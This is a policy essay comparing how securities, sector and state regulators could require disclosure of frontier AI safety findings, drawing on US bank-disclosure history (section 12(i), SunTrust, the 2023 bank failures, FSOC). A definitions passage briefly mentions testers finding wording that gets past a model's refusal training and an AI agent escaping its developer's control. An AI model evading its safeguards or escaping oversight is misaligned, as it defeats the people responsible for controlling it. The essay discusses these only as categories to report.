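# Which regulator should require disclosure of frontier AI safety findings when several have authority

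## Safety findings and the regulators that can ask for them

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test these models for dangerous abilities and sometimes find them. If a test shows that a new model could help a person with modest training build a biological weapon, for example, the developer has to decide whom to tell, how soon, and whether to make the finding public.

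In the United States, more than one regulator can require an AI developer to disclose safety findings. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which decides what companies must tell investors, can demand some of what the developer knows if the company has sold shares to the public. States have begun to demand some of it under their own AI laws, and bills in Congress would let federal officials demand it too. These authorities want the information for different purposes, so a report that satisfies one may be useless to another, and one may need to receive in confidence a detail that another would make the company publish.

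### What developers learn about their models

A safety finding is whatever a developer or an outside tester learns about a model's dangerous capabilities, failed safeguards or harmful incidents. The weapon test above is a capability result, which measures what a model can do when a skilled tester tries to draw the ability out. Nobody has come to harm, and the developer may not have released the model. A safeguard failure is a failure of the protections around the model, for instance when a tester finds wording that gets past its training to refuse. An incident is an event that has already happened, such as the theft of a model or an agent (software that acts without constant human supervision) escaping its developer's control.

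Developers also write assessments of the risks of internal use, which is running a model inside the company before any customer has it. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reports on a framework from the group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would have firms disclose one kind of internal use, the use of AI to develop new models.

Incidents are the easiest of these to write a reporting rule for, because an incident has a date from which a deadline can run. A capability result has no obvious date, since testing can run for weeks, the result depends on how hard the testers push the model, and staff may disagree about what it means. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill in Congress that would give outside evaluators 72 hours from completing their assessment to tell the Commerce Department if they found an imminent risk of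 certain listed kinds, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays reporting by Politico. That sets a date for the evaluators, though a developer's own staff may well have seen the same result earlier.

### Investors, officials and the public

Investors use safety findings to value a company, since a dangerous capability may lead to costly product delays, lawsuits, lost customers or government orders. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) base their case for securities disclosure on the idea that companies that manage AI risk well should be able to raise capital more cheaply than those that manage it badly. To value the company, an investor needs a finding's conclusion and likely cost, but seldom the test protocol.

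Officials can act on the finding by repeating the test, warning the laboratories or utilities most exposed, or going to court to stop a release. They need technical detail to do any of this, and some of that detail is hazardous. For example, a description of the exact step in making a pathogen that the model helps with would be useful to both a biosecurity official and a would-be attacker. This is the main reason for letting officials receive such detail in confidence.

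Members of the public have fewer ways to act on safety findings. They can choose products, vote, and, if they are researchers or journalists, check companies' claims. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and argued that publication would help consumers and future policymakers make better decisions. It paired publication with third-party evaluation and whistleblower protections so that people would not have to take a developer's word for it.

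One document will rarely serve all these readers, and the drafters of Anthropic's bill seem to have accepted that. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers would publish safety plans and reports on new models, and would send reports of major safety incidents to the Commerce Department.

### What a securities regulator can demand

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public first files a registration document, the S-1, whose "risk factors" list what could harm the investment. Once listed, it files an annual report (Form 10-K), quarterly reports, and a Form 8-K within four business days of certain events. Some events, such as bankruptcy, always require an 8-K. Strauss and colleagues explain that for others the company must judge whether the event is material.

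A fact is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would weigh it in a decision. The Supreme Court set the standard in *TSC Industries v. Northway*, a 1976 case about shareholder votes. An omitted fact is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would have thought it important or, in the Court's other wording, if it would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available. The justices feared that too low a bar would lead managers to bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information".

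That standard works well enough for things that have happened, but a dangerous capability concerns something that might happen. The leading case on such possibilities is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic v Levinson* (1988). Basic Incorporated's officers began merger talks with Combustion Engineering in September 1976, and the company publicly denied the talks three times during 1977 and 1978. In December 1978 its board accepted an offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued, and the Court had to decide when merger talks that might fail become material.

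The Court adopted a test from an earlier appeals case, under which materiality depends on balancing the probability that an event will occur against its anticipated magnitude "in light of the totality of the company activity". A merger in which a small company disappears is about the largest event that can happen to it, so talks about one can become material while the merger is still unlikely. The Court rejected the rule Basic's lawyers wanted, that merger talks are immaterial until the parties have agreed on price and structure. It also rejected the lower court's rule that denying a fact makes it material, however trivial it is.

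*Basic Inc. v. Levinson*, NYU Law's summary of the case, gives the materiality test as probability multiplied by magnitude. The expected loss is the chance of the event times its cost to the company. If a developer thinks an event has a 2 per cent chance of happening and would wipe out a quarter of the company's value, the expected loss is half a per cent of that value. This calculation is useful, but it goes further than the Court did. The justices spoke of balancing, gave no figure above which an expected loss becomes material, and warned against reducing materiality to a formula.

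Applying the test to a weapon finding raises two difficulties. The first is estimating *p*, the probability of the event. In a merger, a court can look for board resolutions, instructions to bankers and actual negotiations. A company's files contain no similar evidence about a stranger who may one day misuse its model, and Bommasani and colleagues note that experts disagree on how probable the severe harms from AI are. The second is that the Court said it was not addressing other kinds of contingent or speculative information, such as earnings forecasts, so applying the test to model risks is an extrapolation, though a natural one.

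The other, more important difficulty is *M*. In *Basic*, magnitude means magnitude for the company, so harm to outsiders counts only to the extent that it affects shareholders. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only where a disaster was foreseeable and imminent, with disaster meaning more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Paying in full for $1 billion in damage would cost the company less than 0.1% of that valuation, so a disaster as the draft bill defines it could have little effect on the share price.

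A safety finding might also cost a company far more than the expected damages, because governments and customers react. CNA reports that in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. A finding that makes such an order likely could be material even if the expected damages are small. But investors would then learn about the order's effect on revenue, and might learn very little about the danger that led to it.

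Basic's side argued that early disclosure can wreck a deal. The Court replied that the value of secrecy is relevant to whether a company has a duty to disclose a fact, but not to whether the fact is material to investors. By the same reasoning, a developer could not call a weapon finding immaterial on the ground that publishing it would be dangerous.

A company does not have a duty to disclose every material fact, so material facts often stay private lawfully. One part of Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general anti-fraud rule, forbids untrue statements of material fact and omissions that make a company's other statements misleading. Silence alone does not violate it unless the company had a duty to speak. The U.S. Supreme Court limited private suits over silence further in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024). Macquarie owned terminals that stored a high-sulphur fuel oil,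 and it did not discuss a coming international cap on sulphur in shipping fuel. When it later announced a drop in contracted storage, its shares fell 41 per cent. Investors sued, saying that SEC rules had required Macquarie to disclose the trend. The Court unanimously held that a pure omission cannot support a private suit under that part of Rule 10b-5, even if SEC rules required the disclosure. Investors can still sue over half-truths, and the SEC can still enforce its own disclosure requirements.

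A developer that has told investors its safeguards prevent misuse, and knows of a test in which they failed, may have told a half-truth. A developer with the same test result that has said nothing about misuse is less exposed to private lawsuits under Rule 10b-5. The rules are stricter for registration documents, because the Securities Act of 1933 separately makes it unlawful to omit a material fact that the law requires in them.

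All of this assumes that the company files reports. Unlisted companies must obey the anti-fraud rules but generally don't have to make regular public disclosures. The exception is large companies, which SEC staff say must register if they have more than $10 million in assets and either 2,000 holders of record or 500 who are not accredited investors (people the law treats as wealthy or expert enough to need less protection). Before the JOBS Act of 2012, the threshold was 500 holders of any kind. Strauss and colleagues point out that an investment vehicle pooling many people's money counts as one holder and that employees paid in stock do not count at all, so a company can grow very large and stay below the threshold. They want Congress to reverse the 2012 changes.

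Anthropic has since chosen to come under the reporting rules, but OpenAI has not. In September, OpenAI ruled out a 2026 listing, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). It is seeking private money at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). If both companies ran the same weapon test in December 2026 and got the same result, Anthropic would have to consider it for its SEC filings, while OpenAI would have no such filings to make.

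### What a sector regulator can demand

A sector regulator, such as a bank supervisor or the federal mine safety agency, oversees safety or soundness in one industry. Its authority comes from the activity, so it applies whether a company is publicly traded or has a single owner. The regulator exists to protect people who may hold no shares, such as depositors, miners or, in the AI case, anyone within reach of the weapon. It can therefore ask for a finding that would not affect the share price. It can also ask for working papers such as test protocols, logs and raw results, whereas a securities regulator would normally want the company's account of what they mean for the business. Companies often hand over such papers in confidence, partly because they contain trade secrets and partly because confidentiality makes it easier to get frank answers.

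Researchers disagree about which approach suits AI. Strauss and colleagues prefer materiality because it is based on effects on a company's operations, customers and finances, which courts and investors already understand, rather than on "abstract" capabilities. Their examples of a material AI incident include systematic model failures, major service outages and errors that require remediation for many customers. A test showing that an unreleased model could help with a weapon fits none of these. Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy should draw on modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as well as on harms that have already occurred. Their view seems stronger for the weapon finding, because the point of knowing about the capability is to act before it has any effects.

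Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings made between November 2022 and September 2025 and found that they dealt almost exclusively with commercial ventures, such as licensing deals and computing contracts. The filings show how listed companies in general treated AI, but they cannot show what a frontier developer would have filed, because Anthropic and OpenAI were both unlisted throughout the period.

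### The bodies with a claim

The SEC already has authority over listed companies and over fraud by any company that raises money from investors. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, and New York has placed its AI oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services.

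No federal AI statute existed as of October 2026, but there were several candidates for a federal role. Anthropic's draft names the Commerce Department, which already houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing and standards body. A House bill of June 2026 would require developers to report dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the SEC, leads a federal task force on relations with developers. Others have proposed a new AI safety agency or a self-regulatory organisation, which the industry would fund and which would write and enforce binding rules under a government agency's supervision. The usual model for such an organisation is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates stockbrokers.

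### Devices for keeping overlapping rules aligned

When several authorities can ask for the same finding, legislators have a few standard ways to keep the authorities' rules consistent. One is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Preemption can be total, or it can set a floor that displaces only weaker state laws and leaves states free to demand more. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

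A comply-or-explain duty leaves both regulators with their authority but requires one of them to follow a common standard or explain why it has not. (Corporate governance codes use the same phrase for a duty on companies.) Section 12(i) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which covers bank securities, is the chief American example. When the common standard is a recommendation from another body, the duty is usually called "act or explain".

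A deference clause lets a company satisfy one regulator's rule by complying with another regulator's equivalent rule. Under such a clause, a developer that had reported a stolen model to the Commerce Department might not have to file a second report in California. The clause's effect depends heavily on who decides whether two rules are equivalent. Two duties to warn officials of the same theft probably are equivalent. A duty to warn officials is much harder to equate with a duty to inform shareholders, because a company can fulfill the first with a confidential technical report that shareholders never see.

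## Bank disclosure since 1934: follow the securities rules or publish reasons

Section 12(i) covers banks that sell their own shares to the public. It makes bank supervisors, rather than the SEC, responsible for regulating what those banks tell investors. The supervisors must match the SEC's rules or publish reasons for departing from them. They have had this duty since 1974, so there is a long record of how well a sector regulator does a securities regulator's job.

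### How bank shares stayed outside the SEC

Congress wrote the first federal securities laws during the Depression and mostly left banks out of them. The Securities Act of 1933, which governs the sale of new shares, exempts shares issued by banks, largely because government examiners already inspected the banks. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 governs later trading and companies' regular reports to investors. At first, only companies listed on a stock exchange had to file these reports, and most bank shares traded through dealers instead.

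In 1964 Congress extended those duties to companies whose shares traded off the exchanges, if they had more than $1 million in assets and enough shareholders (eventually 500). Many banks met that test. They had the same duties as other companies, but the new section 12(i) transferred the SEC's powers over bank securities to the three federal agencies that supervised banks: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks; the Federal Reserve; and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks.

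Insurance companies also had their own regulators, but Congress treated them differently from banks by deferring to state regulation. Under a clause still in the Act, which the Federal Reserve's *Securities Exchange Act of 1934* reproduces, an insurer whose shares trade off the exchanges does not have to register them if its home state collects a standard annual statement, regulates shareholder votes, and controls insiders' trading in roughly the way federal law does.

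The bank agencies' rules did not have to resemble the SEC's until October 1974, when Congress required it in Public Law 93-495, a banking statute.

Few banks now come under section 12(i), because most public banks have a holding company that owns them and issues the shares. The holding company is not a bank, so it files with the SEC. A bank can therefore change its securities regulator by changing its corporate structure. According to *Bank Financial Disclosures* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, 11 public banks had no holding company at the end of 2025. One of them, with more than $80 billion in assets, had dropped its holding company that October, which moved it from SEC review to OCC review.

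### What section 12(i) requires

The section first assigns national banks to the OCC, state-chartered banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System to the Federal Reserve, and other insured banks to the FDIC. Each agency takes over the SEC's power to "administer and enforce" the provisions on share registration, periodic reports, shareholder votes, takeover offers and insiders' holdings of the company's stock for its own banks.

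The list leaves out section 10(b), the fraud provision behind Rule 10b-5. The SEC can therefore still pursue a bank that deceives its investors, even though the bank doesn't file reports with it.

For the provisions on the list, the agencies must issue "substantially similar regulations" to the SEC's. An agency may depart from an SEC rule only if it finds that a similar rule for banks is not necessary or appropriate to serve the public interest or protect investors. It must then publish that finding, with "the detailed reasons therefor", in the Federal Register. The agencies had 120 days from the law's enactment to publish their first rules or reasons, and they have 60 days after any later change by the SEC.

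Suppose the SEC began to require every listed company to report its largest customers. The law would require the FDIC, within 60 days, either to publish a similar rule for its banks or to explain in print why bank investors did not need one.

An agency might do nothing for some time before anyone objected. Section 12(i) gives the SEC no power to reject a bank agency's rule or its reasons, sets no penalty for missing the deadline, and does not define "substantially similar". It also covers only the text of regulations, so an agency could copy every SEC rule and still pay little attention to what banks filed under them.

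### The SEC's review in 1975

In March 1975, about a week after the 120 days ran out, Representative Wright Patman, who chaired a House banking subcommittee, asked the SEC whether the rules the agencies had proposed were substantially similar to its own. The SEC's chairman, Ray Garrett Jr., replied in September with a letter, *Proposed revisions to Regulation F of the Federal Reserve System* (1975). More than six months after the deadline, he was still writing about proposed rules. His staff considered them substantially similar to the SEC's except on audits, lines of business and the yearly description of the company.

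The most serious difference was over audits. The SEC required an independent accountant to audit a company's financial statements, including those of banks whose holding companies filed with it. All three bank agencies proposed to keep accepting statements verified by the bank's own accounting officer and internal auditor. They said they had not yet decided whether independent audits were necessary, and they asked for comments. That was reasonable in a proposal, but under section 12(i) an agency is supposed to match an SEC rule unless it has found the rule unnecessary.

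The bank agencies did have a reason for departing from the SEC's rule on lines of business. The SEC required companies to break down their revenue by line of business or class of product, in categories chosen by management. The bank agencies answered that banks were mainly in one business, commercial banking, and the Comptroller added that federal law confined national banks to it. This was reasonable for a small bank that took deposits and made loans. It was less convincing for a bank with several large services, because the Federal Reserve's proposal would have required such a bank to list its services without showing how much each one earned.

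The third difference was that the SEC, the Comptroller and the FDIC all wanted a description of the business in every annual report, while the Federal Reserve wanted only the changes since the previous year. Garrett listed what a bank with no changes could leave out, including its competitive position, its number of employees and any concentration in its loans. An investor would have had to search through years of old reports to find these facts.

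Garrett also briefly mentioned a gap that the law permitted. SEC guidelines asked management to explain any material change in revenue or expenses and to warn readers when past earnings were a poor guide to future ones, but the bank agencies did not appear to have anything comparable. The 1974 law covered "rules and regulations and not" guidelines or staff opinions, so the agencies did not have to match the SEC's guidelines or explain why they hadn't. This limit became more important over time because much of what the SEC expects from companies comes from staff guidance and comments on individual filings.

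### Adopting the SEC's rules by cross-reference

For two decades the FDIC kept its own version of most of the SEC's rules and updated it occasionally, but the two sets diverged. The FDIC described the differences in the Federal Register (1997) when it abandoned the approach. It had required banks to register their shares once they had $1 million in assets and 500 shareholders, while the SEC had raised its asset threshold to $10 million. The FDIC let any shareholder put two proposals to the annual meeting, while the SEC allowed only one, and only from shareholders who had held at least $1,000 worth of shares, or 1 per cent of the company's shares, for a year. The FDIC also had no equivalent of the SEC's rules on suspending trading and removing a company's shares from an exchange.

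The FDIC was stricter than the SEC about who had to register and more generous to shareholders who wanted to make proposals, so these differences were not cases of a lenient supervisor protecting its banks. They look like the result of neglect, and the FDIC defended none of them when it removed them.

The 60-day deadline was probably unrealistic for an agency that rewrote each SEC change in its own words. When the FDIC proposed its new approach in June 1996, it allowed 90 days for public comment alone.

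Under the new approach, the FDIC adopted the SEC's rules by cross-reference. It deleted most of its own text and told banks to follow the "applicable and currently effective" SEC regulations, reading "FDIC" wherever they mentioned the Commission. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the agency that then supervised savings institutions had already done the same. Only one bank and one accounting firm commented on the 1996 proposal, and both broadly supported it.

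When the FDIC wrote its own rules, its banks stayed under the old rule if the SEC made a change and the FDIC did nothing. Once the FDIC cross-referenced the SEC's rules instead, SEC changes applied to its banks automatically, and the FDIC had to act to exempt them. The duty to explain then fell on an agency that chose to differ from the SEC, as Congress had wanted.

Because banks would now be using SEC forms, the FDIC worried mainly that some might send them to the SEC by mistake and break the law by failing to file with the FDIC. It therefore ordered banks to print the FDIC's name prominently on the cover.

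### The departures that the FDIC published

The FDIC kept some rules of its own in 1997 and published its reasons. The most specific reasons concerned proxy statements, the documents shareholders receive before they vote. The SEC required an advance draft only if the meeting would deal with something out of the ordinary. The FDIC required one before every meeting, at least ten days ahead for a routine meeting and 15 days for any other. Its staff had found that banks made their most basic mistakes in the routine statements. Without an advance draft, the FDIC would discover a mistake too late and have to order a new meeting or leave the matter until the following year. This is the kind of reason section 12(i) calls for. It comes from the agency's experience with its own banks, and a reader can judge whether it justifies the extra work.

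The FDIC also kept a stricter rule than the SEC's on loans to insiders, such as a bank's directors. The SEC required disclosure of certain insider debts above $60,000 if they had favourable terms or carried unusual risk. Since 1965, the FDIC had also required banks to disclose large loans to insiders whatever their terms. It explained that it was keeping this requirement because insiders still borrowed significant amounts despite the limits in banking law. It gave no figures and added little beyond its staff's belief that the rule was in the public interest. One of the two commenters had opposed keeping the rule.

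The departure most relevant to safety findings concerned legal proceedings. Section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act lets bank supervisors take formal action against a bank, for instance by ordering it to stop an unsafe practice. The FDIC's rule "deemed" any section 8 proceeding to be material, so a bank had to disclose it to investors. An SEC filer facing action from a safety regulator would normally have to weigh the probability and magnitude of the consequences, as in *Basic*. The FDIC had made that judgement in advance for all section 8 proceedings, so a bank could no longer argue that one was too small or too uncertain to interest its shareholders.

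The least detailed explanation was for the FDIC's decision to accept only paper filings, which made them harder to get. By then the SEC required companies to file electronically through EDGAR, its public database. The FDIC said it was studying whether electronic filing was feasible. In the same rule, it stopped making filings available at the regional Federal Reserve Banks because hardly anyone had asked to see them there. Investors would have to inspect them in Washington or order copies. Congress had asked for "detailed reasons", but no one was responsible for checking whether the reasons were detailed enough.

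### The Sarbanes-Oxley extension of 2002

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002 in response to the accounting frauds at Enron and other companies. The act added to the list in section 12(i), making the bank agencies responsible for applying its new rules to their own banks. These included rules on audit committees, executives' personal certification of financial reports, the return of bonuses after misconduct, and internal financial controls.

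The agencies moved at very different speeds. The Federal Reserve's interim rule, *Reporting and Disclosure Requirements for State Member Banks* (2002), took effect on 13 September 2002, 45 days after the Act. The OCC did not publish its final rule, *Reporting and Disclosure Requirements for National Banks* (2003), until December 2003, when the SEC's certification rules had been in force for more than 15 months. The OCC itself cited the 60-day limit in a footnote. The delay probably did less harm than its length suggests, because some of the new requirements amended provisions that the OCC already applied by cross-reference, and only about 25 national banks had registered shares. The OCC received no comments on its proposal.

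The OCC also found a gap in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 906 makes it a crime for executives to knowingly certify a false financial report, but it refers to reports filed with the SEC, and national banks filed theirs with the OCC. The Justice Department had to decide whether the crime applied to them, and the OCC told the banks to keep filing the certifications in the meantime. Whenever Congress writes a law with the SEC in mind, someone has to check how it applies to companies that file elsewhere.

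Congress also left section 408 of the Act off the list in section 12(i), and this omission had larger consequences. Section 408 requires the SEC to review each listed company's filings at least once every three years "for the protection of investors". The bank agencies thus had to apply nearly all of the SEC's disclosure rules, but no law expressly required them to review the resulting filings as the SEC did.

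### SunTrust's loan-loss reserves

When a holding company owns a bank, supervisors examine the bank and the SEC reviews the parent's filings. In 1998 this overlap led to an open dispute over the reserves of SunTrust, a large bank holding company that was trying to buy another, Crestar.

A loan-loss reserve is an allowance for loans that borrowers will not repay, and adding to it reduces the bank's reported profit that year. Supervisors tend to like large reserves because they help a bank survive a recession. The SEC worried that bankers could use them to disguise their results. According to American Banker's *SEC Wrong in Debate Over Loan Loss Reserves*, the SEC's position was that banks set aside too much in good years, understating their earnings, and drew on the excess in bad years, overstating them.

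After an SEC review, SunTrust agreed to restate three years of results. It cut its additions to loan-loss reserves by $25 million for 1994, $35 million for 1995 and $40 million for 1996, according to American Banker's *SunTrust Yields In Tug-of-War With SEC Over Loss Reserves*. The change raised its after-tax profit for those years by a total of $61 million. SunTrust's reserve was close to the industry average, at 1.79 per cent of loans at the end of September 1998 compared with 1.82 per cent for the industry.

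The SEC infuriated bankers by refusing to clear the shareholder documents for the Crestar deal until SunTrust cut its reserves by $100 million. The Federal Reserve had approved the deal, and the OCC had accepted the reserve policies of SunTrust's banks for years. American Banker's *SEC Is Out of Bounds In Bank Reserves Fight*, an opinion piece, called the SEC's action "commercial blackmail". In American Banker's *SEC Review of SunTrust Sends Warning on Loan-Loss Reserves*, a director of the American Bankers Association said it had come "out of the blue". The SEC and the bank regulators held a hurried meeting and announced that the supervisors still oversaw reserve policy, while the SEC was concerned only with attempts to manipulate earnings. This did not help banks much, because both concerns applied to the same reserve figure.

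Balla and Rose (2011), in *Loan Loss Reserves, Accounting Constraints, and Bank Ownership Structure*, treated the case as a shift from supervisors' priorities towards those of accountants, who want objective and comparable financial statements. They found evidence that publicly held banks, which come directly under the SEC, reserved less for loan losses afterwards. If so, the SEC's demand for clearer disclosure changed how banks outside the dispute prepared for losses.

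Congress intervened in 1999 with section 241 of the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which requires the SEC to consult a bank's federal supervisor, and coordinate comments with it, before acting or giving an opinion on how the bank or its holding company reports loan-loss reserves. This duty is much lighter than the one in section 12(i), because the SEC does not have to follow the supervisor's view or publish reasons for rejecting it. The duty also covers only loan-loss reserves, so it would not apply to a similar dispute over, for example, a bank's exposure to rising interest rates.

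### The banks that failed in 2023

Between March and May 2023, three of the 30 largest American banks failed. Signature Bank and First Republic Bank had no holding companies and filed their annual reports with the FDIC. Silicon Valley Bank had a holding company, SVB Financial Group, which filed with the SEC. In 2026 GAO compared what the three had told investors. The comparison comes close to a natural experiment on whether it mattered which agency received the filings, though three banks are a very small sample.

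All three banks broke at least one of their internal risk limits in 2021 or 2022, and none told its investors.

In its report for 2021, First Republic disclosed a forecast that rising interest rates would increase its net interest income, which is the interest a bank earns minus the interest it pays. It did not disclose its other model, which showed its economic value of equity falling. That measure is the present value of everything the bank expects to receive minus the present value of everything it expects to pay. Banks usually measure their exposure to interest rates in both ways, because when rates rise, income may grow for a while even as old fixed-rate loans lose much of their value. By the second quarter of 2022, the undisclosed model's results had breached the bank's limits, with economic value below zero in some scenarios. The board discussed the matter and agreed to do nothing.

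FDIC OIG (2023), the FDIC's inspector general, named insufficient liquidity as a cause of Signature's failure, meaning that the bank was not able to pay depositors who wanted their money back. It also blamed management for putting rapid growth ahead of controlling risk. Signature broke its own liquidity limits between late 2020 and the third quarter of 2021, then relaxed them in December 2021. FDIC examiners could not see a clear reason for the change. The bank mentioned none of this in the annual report it filed three months later. It reused a passage from the previous year assuring readers that its policies took account of "the source and stability of deposits", although examiners had found that it had no effective way to measure that stability.

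SVB Financial, which filed with the SEC, was no better at disclosing its risks. It published both interest-rate measures for 2021 but left out the more worrying one, economic value, for 2022. Examiners had found that it broke its limits on that measure in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but its annual reports did not disclose the breaches. In April 2022 it changed an assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits in the bank, which made the risk look smaller without reducing it.

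So filing with the SEC did not get investors the information. One reason is that the FDIC's banks followed the SEC's rules by cross-reference, so both groups had the same gap. The SEC does not require companies to report the economic-value measure, and its staff had published no guidance on when a broken risk limit is material. Companies could still disclose more under those rules. GAO looked at four other bank holding companies, all SEC filers, and found one that had disclosed a breach of its economic-value limit and explained why it had decided not to act.

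Where a bank filed its report made a much clearer difference to what happened after the report arrived. At the SEC, one accountant reviews the filing and a second checks the review, with a lawyer if needed. They consider what would matter to that company's investors, and the SEC publishes any comments they send. After the failures, SEC staff wrote to several bank holding companies about these risks. They asked one to describe its board's limits on interest-rate risk and to tell the staff to what extent the board had approved exceptions.

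The FDIC's reviews consisted of a spreadsheet that listed the sections of the annual report and noted whether the bank had included each one. GAO examined the files for five banks, including Signature and First Republic. In four it found no assessment of what the bank had written, and in the fifth it found a limited one about interest rates. The one OCC file it examined was similar, and the Federal Reserve did no reviews after February 2025.

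GAO's comparison probably makes the SEC look somewhat better than it is. GAO selected ten companies that had each received a comment letter, so the comparison can't show how often SEC staff read a filing and miss the problem. The SEC also reviews filings after publication, sometimes years after. A reviewer would have had only a few weeks to question First Republic's report for 2022 before the bank failed.

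Shareholders lost more than $29 billion in Signature and First Republic, and more than $13 billion in Silicon Valley Bank's parent, which filed with the SEC. These figures measure how much money depended on the disclosures, not how much better reviews would have saved.

### Should bank supervisors keep the job?

The best argument for section 12(i) is that supervisors know what goes wrong at banks. The FDIC's rules on insider loans and section 8 proceedings, for example, gave investors information that the SEC's general rules did not. A bank also benefits from having one regulator. SunTrust had two, and had to reduce its reserves to satisfy one even though the other had accepted them.

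The Signature case weakens the argument from expertise. FDIC examiners knew about the bank's poor liquidity management and told its auditor, KPMG, in 2022. The FDIC also received the annual report in which the bank described that management to investors, so it could have noticed that the report differed from its examiners' findings. But it only checked the report for missing sections, and examination findings are confidential in any case. An agency's knowledge does little for investors unless someone there is responsible for checking disclosures against it.

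The argument for having one regulator is also weaker than it was in 1964. Nearly all large public banks now have a holding company, so they already deal with both a supervisor and the SEC. Only the 11 without a holding company avoid dealing with both.

OCC staff told GAO they had not made disclosure reviews a priority because for years they had only one bank to review. An agency with one or two filers has little reason to train specialists, and its staff cannot compare a filing with dozens of others from the same industry the way SEC reviewers do. The other agencies cited their missions. FDIC staff said theirs was mainly the safety of the banking system, and that the law did not expressly tell them to put investors first. Federal Reserve staff said they had no legal responsibility for protecting investors, even though section 12(i) gives the Federal Reserve the SEC's powers over its banks'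 disclosures.

Supervisors also have a reason to dislike some disclosures. Officials at the Federal Reserve and the OCC told GAO that if an auditor publicly doubts a bank can survive, depositors may rush to withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail. That fear is legitimate, but it conflicts with investors' interest in hearing bad news early. GAO did not find that any agency had told a bank to keep quiet, so this is a risk in the design, not a proven cause of what happened in 2023.

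The FDIC has another conflict because it takes over failed banks as receiver and must recover as much as it can for the deposit insurance fund. Shareholders who sue over a failed bank's disclosures may seek some of the same money. In December 2023, just after a court allowed the FDIC to join a federal lawsuit in New York as Signature's receiver, it moved to dismiss the complaint (*Notice of Motion to Dismiss*, 2023). Receivers do this routinely, and the motion is not evidence of how carefully the FDIC had read Signature's reports. But an agency in that position would be defending a lawsuit after a bank failure that might also bring criticism of its own review of the bank's disclosures.

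Comparability used to be a strong argument for the SEC, but cross-reference has mostly answered it, because all public banks now follow nearly the same rules. Access is still a fair complaint. XBRL US (2023), which promotes a standard format for financial data and so has an interest in the matter, pointed out that software could extract Silicon Valley Bank's losses in seconds from machine-readable SEC filings. Investors plainly did not make good use of that in time, but an analyst comparing every bank in the country is still better served by one database than by several.

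On this evidence, the duty to follow or explain has kept the rules fairly well aligned, especially once the agencies adopted the SEC's rules by reference, but it has done nothing to ensure that anyone reads the filings with investors in mind. That favours giving the reviews to the SEC and letting supervisors keep the extra rules that draw on their knowledge of banks. GAO did not recommend this, but asked Congress to consider reassessing who should do the reviews. Since October 2025, the OCC has been discussing with the SEC the less drastic option of reviewing filings together.

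Moving the reviews would still leave companies to decide whether a breach of an internal risk limit is material. GAO recommended that SEC staff publish informal guidance on when a breach is material. The SEC refused, saying that internal limits vary too much from bank to bank for a uniform standard. GAO replied that it was not asking for a uniform standard, and that advice before banks file would help investors more than comments afterwards.

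## Duties to act or explain after the 2008 financial crisis

Section 12(i) coordinates agencies that each oversee their own banks or companies. The 2008 crisis spread across the jurisdictions of such agencies, and in 2010 the United States and the European Union each created new bodies with broader remits. These bodies could recommend standards, and existing regulators had to follow them or explain why not. Legislators chose this arrangement because they did not want the new bodies to overrule the regulators.

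### What section 120 requires

In the United States, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) in the Dodd-Frank Act. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and the heads of the main financial regulators, including the SEC and the Federal Reserve, have votes. Under section 120 of the act, codified in Title 12 of the U.S. Code, the Council may recommend that an agency apply "new or heightened standards and safeguards" to a financial activity. It must first determine that the activity could help serious credit or liquidity problems spread among financial companies, markets or vulnerable communities. It must also consult the agency, invite public comment and take account of the cost to long-term economic growth.

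Once the Council issues a final recommendation, the agency can adopt the standard, adopt a similar one "that the Council deems acceptable", or explain in writing to the Council within 90 days why it will not follow the recommendation. As worded, the 90-day deadline applies only to the explanation. The section sets no deadline for finishing a rule, so an agency that agreed to act could take years.

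This duty is stronger than section 12(i) because the Council decides whether a substitute is close enough to the original, but weaker because the agency sends its reasons to the Council and does not have to publish them. The Council must tell Congress whether agencies followed its recommendations, but it cannot overrule a refusal. If two member agencies disagree about which one regulates a company or product, section 119 lets the Council recommend an answer by a two-thirds vote, but the agencies may ignore it.

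### Money market funds, 2012–2014

The best-known use of section 120 concerned money market funds, which pool investors' cash and lend it for short periods to governments, banks and companies. These funds kept their share price at $1 by ignoring small changes in the value of their assets, so investors treated the shares much like bank deposits. In September 2008 the Reserve Primary Fund, which had lent money to Lehman Brothers, could no longer pay $1 a share. Investors rushed to withdraw from similar funds, and the Treasury guaranteed them.

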